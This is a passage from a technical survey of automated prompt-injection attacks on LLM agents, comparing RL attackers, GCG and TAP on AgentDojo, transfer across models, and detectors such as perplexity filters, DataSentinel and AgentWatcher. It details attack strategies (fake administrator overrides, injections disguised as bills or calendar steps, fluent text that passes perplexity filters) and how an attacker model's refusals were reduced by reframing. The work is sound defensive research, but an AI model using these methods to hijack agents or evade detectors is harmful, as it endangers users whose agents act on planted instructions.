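PISmith's attacks gave worse protection in three of the four settings, but only one of the gaps is large. In the fourth setting, supervised retraining of Qwen3-4B, they gave better protection by a single pair. Even the large gap, 19 against 11, is weak evidence, because if both collections were equally useful and the two results were independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The experiment is better evidence that more attacks don't guarantee better protection than that PISmith's collection is worse.

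He et al. propose that the cause is repetition. Once an attacker model finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn the same reward by reusing that strategy on the next task. Thousands of attacks may then rely on only a few strategies, and a model retrained on those attacks learns to resist just those few.

Both methods try to encourage variety, but they measure it in the wording. RL-Hammer can reward attack prompts for sharing few phrases or for having dissimilar embeddings. Its developers found that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start while keeping the same strategy. PISmith's bonus for varied word choice shrinks once the average reward passes a threshold, so the attacker has less incentive to explore after it finds something that works.

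To measure variety of strategy instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack turned the agent away from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into vectors and looked for a small set of 32 basic strategies that could rebuild them. In symbols, they chose a dictionary D and weights Γ to minimise:

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

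The columns of X are the descriptions and the columns of D are the basic strategies. The first term is the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second penalises large weights, which favours rebuilding each description from only a few strategies. One of the strategies found this way was to present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

Another language model then rates how fully the dictionary explains a new attack, and they rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1. They built dictionaries from each method's attacks at intervals during training and used them to explain the ChatInject attacks. If a search keeps finding new strategies that those attacks also use, the score should rise. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the first two intervals.

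This supports the idea that both searches ran out of new strategies early. It doesn't explain why PISmith's attacks gave less protection than RL-Hammer's, because both scores stalled. Nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement. A dictionary that explains ChatInject badly might also still cover other kinds of attack. He et al. say they haven't shown that narrow coverage is the only cause.

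Their remedy is to pay the attacker model for new strategies:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explanation score)

Success is scored as 1 or 0. A successful attack gets a bonus of 0.1 if the dictionary explains it at 0.9, and 0.8 if the dictionary explains it at 0.2. A failed attack gets nothing, so strange but useless text isn't rewarded. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so a strategy gets little bonus once it is in the dictionary.

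With the coverage reward, the search found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival search, and its dictionary eventually reached about 0.60 in explaining the ChatInject attacks. Retraining on its collection left the fewest hijacked pairs in all four settings. This was the largest collection, so size alone did not make retraining less effective. The searches also differed in how many attacks they found and how they sampled texts, so the coverage reward may not account for all of the improvement.

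The low attack success rates after supervised retraining came with a loss of usefulness, because an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack but also completes fewer tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before retraining, about 15% to 16% after supervised retraining on the two older collections, and 30% after the same retraining on PIPETTE's collection. The full PIPETTE method therefore changes the retraining as well. It teaches the agent to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. It also scores every token by how much more likely it is when the model is told to ignore the injection than when it is told to follow it. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

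The full method reduced genetic search's success on gpt-oss-20b from 37 pairs (92.5%) to 4 (10.0%). The attacker model was small and had about 250 attempts per pair, and He and colleagues expect that the search might succeed more often with a larger budget. They also ran the search only once, against the original model, so it could not find weaknesses that the retraining introduced.

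## Which search works on agents, and whether its results transfer

Papers on gradient-guided search and papers on search with an attacker model mostly use different targets, tasks and budgets, so their success rates are hard to compare. Hofer and colleagues ran one method of each kind, GCG and TAP, on the same AgentDojo tasks. GCG uses gradients to pick token swaps, while TAP uses a language model to write and revise readable texts.

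### GCG and TAP on the same 80 task pairs

In each of AgentDojo's four settings, the experiment paired each of five user tasks with each of four injection tasks, for 80 pairs in total. It ran the search four times per pair with different random seeds, then tested each resulting injection six times. That makes 24 agent runs per pair and 1,920 for each combination of method and model.

GCG searched for 15 tokens to put before a plainly worded instruction and 15 to put after it. It ran for up to 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 strings in total. TAP could test at most 105 texts, which GPT-5 wrote and GPT-5-mini judged. The universal versions searched for a single wrapper that would work with any instruction.

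| Attack | Qwen3-4B, average per run | GPT-5, average per run |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG's results on GPT-5 come from texts found on the small open models, because GCG needs a model's weights. TAP searched on GPT-5 directly.

The two baselines were the plain order alone and the order surrounded by random tokens. Chen and colleagues, who used the same 80 pairs, report that these succeeded 11.2% and 9.7% of the time on Qwen3-4B. GCG therefore about doubled the plain order's success rate, and TAP quadrupled it with far fewer candidates. On Gemma3-4B, GCG raised the rate from 6.7% to 20.2%. Gemma also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so some attacks on it may have failed because it could not use the tools.

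Success rates varied widely between settings, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded about 67% of the time in Slack, where the plain order worked in about a quarter of runs. In the office workspace, the plain order almost never worked, and universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

### What "at least once" means

Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs with GPT-5, compared with about 14% for single-task TAP. Hofer and colleagues describe this as success within four attempts, but each attempt is an injection that they ran six times, so a pair seems to count as a success if any of its 24 runs succeeded. If they had run each injection only once, we would expect four attempts with an average success rate of 4.7% to succeed on at most 19% of pairs, so the 30% figure must include the repeated runs.

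Four universal texts together broke 24 pairs, while 320 texts tailored to single tasks broke about 11. On the pairs they broke, the tailored texts were more reliable, succeeding in about a third of runs, compared with a sixth for the universal texts. An attacker who knows the task and can plant only one text would prefer a tailored one, while an attacker who doesn't know the task but can plant many would prefer universal texts.

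The choice of measure also affects the comparison with AutoInject, the reinforcement-learning method. Chen and colleagues report 42.5% for AutoInject on Qwen3-4B and 36.6% for TAP with GPT-5-mini writing the texts. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP reached 44.6%. AutoInject's attacker model is far smaller than GPT-5-mini or GPT-5, so the differences can't be attributed to the search method alone.

The two rates also seem to count different things. AutoInject's 42.5% is 34 of 80 pairs, which suggests that each pair counts once after up to 260 tries. TAP's rate is an average over repeated runs of finished texts. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, Hofer (2025) reports that universal TAP broke 72.5% of the pairs on Qwen3-4B at least once.

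### Random token swaps did as well as gradients

Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG without gradients, drawing token swaps at random but still keeping the one with the lowest true loss. On the Slack and workspace tasks with Qwen3-4B, this version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the standard one in about 25%. The random version broke 67% of pairs at least once, compared with 50% for the standard one.

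The test covers only 40 pairs on one small model, and results for both versions vary a lot from seed to seed. It is therefore weak evidence that random swaps are better, but decent evidence that gradients add little here. The random version still needs the probability of the target sentence, which many commercial services don't reveal, so an attacker can't run it directly on every agent.

Hofer and colleagues blame the shape of the loss, which probably has many poor local minima where a greedy search gets stuck. Hofer's thesis gives some support for this. Of the 816 GCG results analyzed there, 630 ended with a loss above 4, and those worked 17.1% of the time. The nine that ended below 1 worked 44.4% of the time. However, one injection with a final loss of 27 succeeded in every run. The tokens found by the search had barely made the target sentence more likely, so the plainly worded instruction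 inside the injection may have been the main reason it succeeded.

The position of the tokens made more difference than the gradients. In the workspace setting, 30 tokens split between both sides of the instruction succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 8% when they all came before it and 3% when they all came after. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but placing all the tokens in a suffix worked worst in this test, and many jailbreaking methods search only for a suffix.

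### A stronger attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini writing the texts.

| Search and target | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| One task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger model helped a little on single tasks and a great deal on universal texts, perhaps because a wrapper for unknown orders takes more skill to write than a text for one known case. But each universal rate comes from only four texts, so one unusually good or bad text can change it a lot.

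There is a more serious doubt about the largest gap. Hofer's thesis reports the same 45.2% on Qwen3-4B but names GPT-5-mini as the attacker, with a somewhat larger search tree, so the two accounts can't both be right about which model wrote those texts. Both accounts name GPT-5 as the writer of the universal texts aimed at GPT-5, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.7% is safer evidence that the attacker's capability matters.

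Some of the difference may also arise because GPT-5-mini often refused to write injections. At first, about 47% of the searches ended with an empty text or a refusal. This fell to about 23% after the researchers described the work as defensive research and had the judge score refusals lower. Sometimes the attacker model wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the agent it was under attack. Once a branch of the search contained a refusal, later attempts in that branch tended to be refusals too. GPT-5 wrote better injections and also refused less often, which gave it more usable attempts.

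The judge also limited the search, because it tended to count promises as successes and TAP stops when a score passes a threshold. In the thesis's results for Qwen3-4B, 127 of 265 searches returned a text that the judge had wrongly accepted. The thesis reports no texts that the judge wrongly rejected, but the researchers checked only the final text from each search, so they would have missed any good text the judge discarded earlier. A more accurate judge could therefore make TAP stronger than these results suggest.

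### Hours and model calls

| | One search for one task | One universal search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | about 1.5 hours | about 21.9 hours |
| TAP | about 0.6 hours | about 2.4 hours |

The GCG times are for one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor. A universal search takes longer than a search for a single task, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each task. Four GCG searches on each of 80 pairs take about 480 hours in total. Four universal GCG searches take about 88 hours and did equally well on Qwen3-4B. With TAP, the searches on individual pairs take about 192 hours in total and the universal searches about 10.

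Running time alone understates the cost of using TAP against a resistant model, because the attacker also pays for every call. One universal search in Hofer's thesis tried a single text and took 87 calls and about six minutes to find a wrapper that hijacked Qwen3-4B in 56.9% of runs. Another, aimed at GPT-5, tried all 105 texts over 5.2 hours and returned one that never worked. That search made 7,665 calls, since it tested each text twice on each of 18 training pairs, and each trial required a reply from the agent and a score from the judge.

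### New tasks and new domains

An attack prompt can transfer to new tasks, a new domain or a new model, but success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Hofer and colleagues trained their universal texts on 18 pairs from the workspace, banking and Slack settings, leaving out travel booking. On Qwen3-4B, universal TAP worked nearly as well on new tasks, even in the travel setting, as on its training tasks. A text that imitates an urgent system notice doesn't depend on the agent's task. Hofer's thesis gives universal TAP's travel success rate only as a 21.4% average over Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. The rate on GPT-5 was zero, so the rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 43%.

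GCG's universal texts lost more effectiveness when the tasks changed. They succeeded 25.7% of the time on training pairs and 10.6% in the travel setting, averaged over Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B.

On GPT-5, universal TAP worked at least as well on new task combinations in the three familiar settings as on the training pairs. But it failed in all 480 travel runs, so all 24 pairs it broke were among the 60 from familiar settings. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the texts had adapted to those domains. The travel tasks may also be harder to attack, since the plain order hardly ever worked there even on Qwen3-4B. Training a universal text on travel tasks and testing it on the same 20 travel pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

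### From Qwen3-4B to other models

To test transfer between models, Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts optimised on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs where the texts had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B.

| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
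| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The attacks still worked in about a quarter of runs on a model nearly 60 times the size of the source, so size alone doesn't explain why they failed on models from other developers. Hofer and colleagues attribute that failure to differences in architecture and training. On Qwen3-32B, universal texts kept 76% of their success rate on the source, compared with 40% for single-task texts. Some of that gap may be due to selecting pairs that had worked on the source, which probably inflated the single-task source rate more.

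This test has no baseline for how often the larger Qwen models follow the attacker's order without GCG tokens. Every GCG text contains that order in ordinary words, so some of those models may have obeyed it regardless of the tokens around it. This is less likely for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed a plain order only 0.5% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test on the full AgentDojo benchmark.

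Hofer and colleagues state their conclusion for attacks optimised on small open models in general, but they tested transfer only with GCG texts. TAP's readable texts might transfer better, though indirect evidence suggests that those written for Qwen3-4B would not. A fake administrator override often hijacked Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, while GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's task. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of that task. One was disguised as payment details in a bill the user had asked the agent to handle, and another as a step the agent had to complete before the calendar would accept changes. A search on Qwen3-4B is unlikely to find texts like these, because it usually stops when a cruder one succeeds.

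### Evidence for wider transfer

Chen and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to attackers. They trained AutoInject suffixes on GPT-5 nano, using five banking pairs with at most 260 tries each, then reused them on eight pairs from all four settings. The suffixes succeeded 48.3% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 55.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, every suffix follows a hand-written message that impersonates the user. AgentDojo has a nearly identical template without a suffix, and that template's success rates on the full benchmark indicate how much of this apparent transfer might be due to the message.

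| Target | Similar template alone, full benchmark | Message with transferred suffix, eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (source) | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.9% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 55.8% |

The columns cover different tasks, so the differences between them only roughly show how much the suffix added. It may have added nothing on GPT-4.1 nano. It probably helped on the last two models, but confirming that would require testing the bare message on the same eight pairs.

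Attack success also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When Chen and colleagues kept the attacker's instruction the same and varied the user's request across 16 banking tasks, the attack succeeded 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 55.8% on the eight mixed pairs. Each of those eight pairs can shift the average by 12.5 points. Users could also easily notice the attack on the mixed pairs, because Gemini completed only 6.7% of their tasks, down from 50% without an attack.

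The suffix that repeats a church word worked on 70 pairs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 on GPT-4o mini and 46 on GPT-4.1 nano. These counts are not evidence that the suffix itself transfers. Even 70 pairs is only 7.4% of the benchmark, well below the AgentDojo template's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a suffix, though the search may not have tried the suffix on every pair.

The two studies differ in nearly everything that could affect transfer. GCG's texts came from a small open model, consisted of odd tokens around a bare instruction, and were aimed mostly at models that resist injection well. AutoInject's suffixes came from a commercial model, followed a persuasive message, and were tested on other cheap commercial models, two of them from the same developer. These differences could explain most of the disagreement. Checking this would require testing both kinds of text, with and without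 the searched tokens, on the same tasks and targets. Neither study tried AutoInject's suffixes on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also seldom transferred from weak models to strong ones. Hofer and colleagues cite 95 attacks from that contest that succeeded on a Qwen model but failed on every closed model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* adds that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better one to search on.

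### When the attacker model carries over

An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the attack texts, having it write a new text for each new task. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained attacker models by reinforcement learning on one group of AgentDyn tasks, all about GitHub. The training targeted GPT-5 nano first, then two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The trained attackers remained effective on AgentDyn's shopping and daily-life tasks, including against target models they had not trained against. They also remained effective on AgentDojo, but there each attacker faced the target it had trained against, so this result is evidence of transfer between benchmarks, not between models.

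A trained attacker doesn't always generalise. Chen and colleagues also tested RL-Hammer, whose attacker model writes a new text for each task. After training on 114 banking tasks, it hijacked GPT-5 nano on only two of the eight mixed pairs, both from banking. The training in *Climbing the Hill* also covered only one domain, so narrow training can't be the whole explanation. The methods and targets also differ, and the two results don't show which difference mattered.

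### What these targets can tell us about agents in late 2026

Qwen3-4B is convenient for experiments because searches on it are fast and often succeed, but the results may misrank the methods for stronger targets. Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with an evolutionary search based on the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*. AutoInject reached 42.5% on Qwen3-4B and the evolutionary search 40.0%, and the two tied on Gemma3-4B. On GPT-5 nano's banking tasks, AutoInject reached 36.6% and the evolutionary search 13.9%. Chen and colleagues gave the evolutionary search a much smaller model and budget than its designers used, so the gap is weak evidence of how well that method can perform. It does show that methods that perform similarly on small models can differ on a harder one. Results on small models still apply directly to agents that run on such models, which some developers choose for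 cost or speed.

GPT-5's rate of about 5% is out of date as an estimate for current agents. It is hard to say by how much, because newer models may resist injections better, but newer attacker models may also write better ones. The rate also depends partly on GPT-5's tendency to ask for more details, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack. A real user might notice the strange question and stop the agent, or might just answer it.

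The change in which kinds of text worked may stay relevant longer than the percentages. If models keep getting better at ignoring open commands, attackers have more reason to write text that resembles the bills, plugin notices and instructions an agent is supposed to act on. The evidence for that change is still thin, since it comes from reading the few texts that succeeded on one model.

Poor transfer from small open models also gives limited protection to an agent built on a commercial model, because anyone who can pay for access can search on that model directly. An attacker who doesn't know the agent's exact prompt or tools can build a similar agent to practise on. The attack texts then only have to transfer to new tasks on the same model, and those found by universal TAP did so on GPT-5 within familiar domains.

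## Detectors that read the text

Developers can screen what an agent reads, even though they can't stop attackers from practising on the same commercial model. A detector scores each tool result before the agent acts on it. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the result or stops the task. The true-positive rate is the share of injected inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

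Some detectors, such as the one proposed in *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), measure a model's internal activations, but most read only the text. They check whether it is improbably worded, resembles known attacks, can divert a second model, or conflicts with the user's request.

### Improbable wording

Perplexity filters exploit the fact that gradient-guided searches usually produce noise. For a text X of |X| tokens, the filter averages the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it:

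log perplexity(X) = −(1/|X|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

An average over a long text can hide a short attack. Suppose 200 ordinary tokens in an email average 2.5 on this scale, and an attacker adds 15 tokens that average 9. The whole email then averages 2.95, which may be normal for an email with a few names and dates. A windowed filter avoids this by averaging over short stretches, such as ten tokens at a time, and flagging the text if any stretch's average is above the threshold.

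Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed filters on GCG jailbreaks against five open models. The windowed filter caught practically all of them, and the plain one missed at most 1%. On ordinary requests, the plain filter raised false alarms about 6% of the time and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one request in ten untenable, but thought a filter might still help choose which prompts to send to another check. Tool results may cause more false alarms than chat requests, since account numbers and file paths are also hard to predict.

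The filter measures only how probable the wording is, so it passes harmful instructions written in fluent text. The fake administrator's order that TAP generated for the calendar example, for instance, is ordinary English. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text.

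*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured how well perplexity separates clean documents from those that language models wrote for an attack on question-answering systems. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random planted document has higher perplexity than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.548 on general questions and 0.760 on questions that require combining several documents. On financial questions it was 0.197, because the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. Flagging unusually fluent text instead would penalise the most clearly written genuine documents. Perplexity was measured with Llama-2-7B, which also wrote some of the planted documents. Those documents probably had lower perplexity than they would have had if an unrelated model had written them.

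### Resemblance to known attacks

A trained classifier can catch readable attacks. Its developer collects injected and clean texts and fine-tunes a small language model to tell them apart, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Most open classifiers have fewer than 600 million parameters, which makes them small enough to run on every tool result.

Trained classifiers rely on new attacks resembling those in their training data. Most also don't receive the user's request, so they give an installation command in a README the same score whether the user asked the agent to install the project or only to summarise it. If the clean and injected training texts differ in topic or layout, the classifier may learn to detect that difference instead of the injections.

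### The power to divert a second model

Known-answer detection tests whether a tool result diverts a model from its instructions. The software picks a random secret key, which attackers can't know even if they know how the test works. It then tells a second model to repeat the key and ignore the tool result that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the tool result has probably diverted the model, and the software flags that result.

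The test assumes that a text able to hijack the agent will also divert the second model, which may not be true of text tuned to one particular model. A clean text can also fail the test if it is long or full of ordinary instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that known-answer detection had a false-positive rate of up to 10% on some tasks and missed up to 21% of injections found by optimisation.

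Their remedy was to make the second model easier to divert, since the model isn't doing any real work and each diversion exposes an attack. They train it in a contest with a simulated attacker, which in outline is a minimax problem:

choose θ to minimise the maximum, over injected texts x′, of [error on clean text + error on x′]

Here θ stands for the second model's weights. The model makes an error on clean text if it fails to repeat the key, and on injected text if it repeats the key. Training alternates between two steps.

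1. With the weights fixed, a gradient-guided search revises the injected texts so that the second model still repeats the key. The texts must also make the application's main model carry out the attacker's task, which rules out texts that pass the test only because they do nothing.
2. With the texts fixed, fine-tuning changes the weights so that the second model repeats the key after clean text and fails to repeat it after these injections.

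In tests with seven user tasks and nine kinds of attack, DataSentinel had a false-positive rate close to 0 and missed at most 7% of injections. It did worse when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. For example, a spammer wants a spam filter to do its usual job but get the wrong answer, and can choose misleading words without giving any instruction that would divert a model. Agents that compare products or sort job applications have the same problem, because an attacker may only want to bias the result.

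### Conflict with the user's request

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that reads both the user's request and the tool result. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, asked two such models whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. The score came from the probabilities of the first word of the answer:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

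A judge can in principle accept the README's installation command when the user wants the project installed and reject it otherwise. But the judge also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to influence the verdict. The verdict also depends on how the developer words the question.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that gives the judge written rules and only a small part of what the agent has read. The system runs after the agent has chosen an action but before the software executes it.

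1. A language model (Llama-3.1-8B by default) processes the user's request, everything the agent has retrieved and the chosen action. The program records how much attention the action's tokens pay to each retrieved token.
2. It averages this attention over windows of ten tokens and picks the three windows with the highest averages. It adds the 150 tokens before each window and the 50 after it, so the judge reads at most 630 tokens of retrieved text.
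3. A second model with 4 billion parameters compares this text with the rules, the user's request and the action. It writes a short explanation, answers yes or no and, if the answer is yes, quotes the injection.

One rule defines an injection as text that tries to take control of the agent away from the original task. Another exempts instructions that the agent needs for the task. Developers can add their own, such as a rule that nothing in Alice's email counts as an injection if the user asked the agent to read it. That rule would prevent some false alarms, but it would also exempt injections from any attacker who can write to the source the user named. In the calendar example, the injection was in the entry for the event the user had asked about.

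On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of two standard attacks on GPT-4o mini from 22% to 1% or less, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. On AgentDyn, where more tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of ordinary tasks. Wang, Zou and colleagues concede that harmless instructions can be hard to tell from malicious ones.

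The attention step seems to have contributed little on AgentDojo, where the judge did about as well when given all the retrieved text. It helped more on some long documents. In a code-completion test, for example, plain injected instructions succeeded 3% of the time with the step and 10% without it. Each check took about eight seconds on a data-centre processor, so the detector's developers recommend running it only before risky actions such as executing shell commands.

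The same experiments cast doubt on DataSentinel's low error rates. With DataSentinel in place, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded 13% to 14% of the time. Average scores also fell when there was no attack, from 0.58 to 0.14 on one set of questions about long texts and from 1.0 to 0.08 on a test of finding the right passage. A plausible reason is that a model trained to be easily diverted also fails to repeat the key after reading several pages of harmless text.

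### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most of what an agent reads is clean, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, 10 of which contain injections. A detector with a true-positive rate of 82%, the best result on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison, and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch about 8 injections and raise about 100 false alarms.

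| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only about one alarm in 13 is correct. In general, if a share π of outputs contains injections:

share of alarms that are correct = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The share of text that contains injections may be far lower on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found about 8 pages with injections per million addresses. At that rate, the same detector would raise roughly 1,500 false alarms for every correct alarm. The share in an office agent's inbox is unknown.

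False alarms also add up within a task. If each clean output has a 1% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, an agent that reads 20 outputs per task gets at least one false alarm in about 18% of its tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep that below 5%, the false-positive rate would have to be under about 0.26%.

The formula is a fair guide, although false alarms are not really independent because similar outputs tend to get similar scores. In Liu's AgentDojo test, tasks had about 3.5 outputs each, so two detectors that each flagged about 30% of clean outputs should have stopped about 70% of tasks. They actually stopped 69% and 60%.

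The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Stopping the task loses the user's work. Asking the user to confirm is less disruptive at first, but people who see a dozen false warnings for each real one may start approving actions without reading the warnings.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Developers often choose detectors by their scores on public benchmarks. Liu tested 15 open or licensed detectors and the two judge models to see whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent.

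The test needs tool outputs that are known to be clean. AgentDojo comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model or any injection, which gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks. For the injected versions, Liu put an attack in every place an attacker could write to and ran the same calls again. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching each output for the attack text can miss injections because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats results. For one of the standard attacks, that search had labelled every injected output as clean.

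Liu repeated this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller would control. The third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

The table shows the share of injections each detector catches when its threshold allows 1% false alarms on that benchmark. The column on stopped tasks instead uses each detector's default threshold and counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's clean outputs.

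| Detector | Clean AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
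| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge, Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| TestSavant | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2, small | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
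| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was by far the best detector on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20% of the clean outputs. Some harmless outputs scored extremely high, including a message saying only that a password had been updated, which scored 1.00. Raising the threshold enough to let such messages through also let through nearly all the attacks.

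Liu compared detector rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only 15 detectors, a value of 0.28 could reflect a moderate relationship or none. Rankings by false alarms agreed much better between the two agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67. A developer can therefore use a detector's false alarms on some tool outputs to help predict its false alarms on others, but false alarms on ordinary prose are not a useful guide. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs.

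The AgentDojo detection rates are less certain than their reported precision implies. Liu set each threshold on the same clean outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors. Those 585 clean outputs also seem to be 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. If so, a 1% false-positive allowance amounts to one or two distinct outputs, so a single unusual message can greatly change a detector's result. The Llama judge's detection rate of 55.3% has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. τ-bench provides 1,533 clean outputs, so its thresholds depend less on individual messages.

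PIGuard's false alarms also appear less disruptive in Wang, Zou and colleagues' experiments, where the detector reduced the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by only two percentage points. They ran a real agent, which might finish its task even if the software drops a password confirmation, whereas Liu counts any flag as a stopped task. The detector also received text differently in the two papers, which could contribute to the gap.

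### What the training data explains

Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. These inputs contained none of the attacks Liu used for testing, but they came from the same generator as the test inputs and used the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's score on BIPIA is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other text.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu hid InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help PIGuard detect it in unfamiliar text, though only nine attacks were missing from the training data.

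Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of its training datasets, which consist of instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and found none of the test attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs in the same form as their training inputs, and that having trained on the same attack strings matters less.

This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors with enough public training data to audit, but it fits some others less well. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, although its developers say they trained it on agent inputs. The documentation for Prompt Guard 2 mentions no such training, yet its larger version caught 69.4%. A detector trained on chat prompts may still recognise AgentDojo's attacks because they openly address the model and tell it what to do, much as direct injections do.

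Detection rates also depend on the kind of attack. BIPIA includes injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task, and only PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of the code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change how the model answers the user's own question. The question in its prompt was about unrequested actions, so the judge might have caught more attacks with a different question, perhaps with more false alarms.

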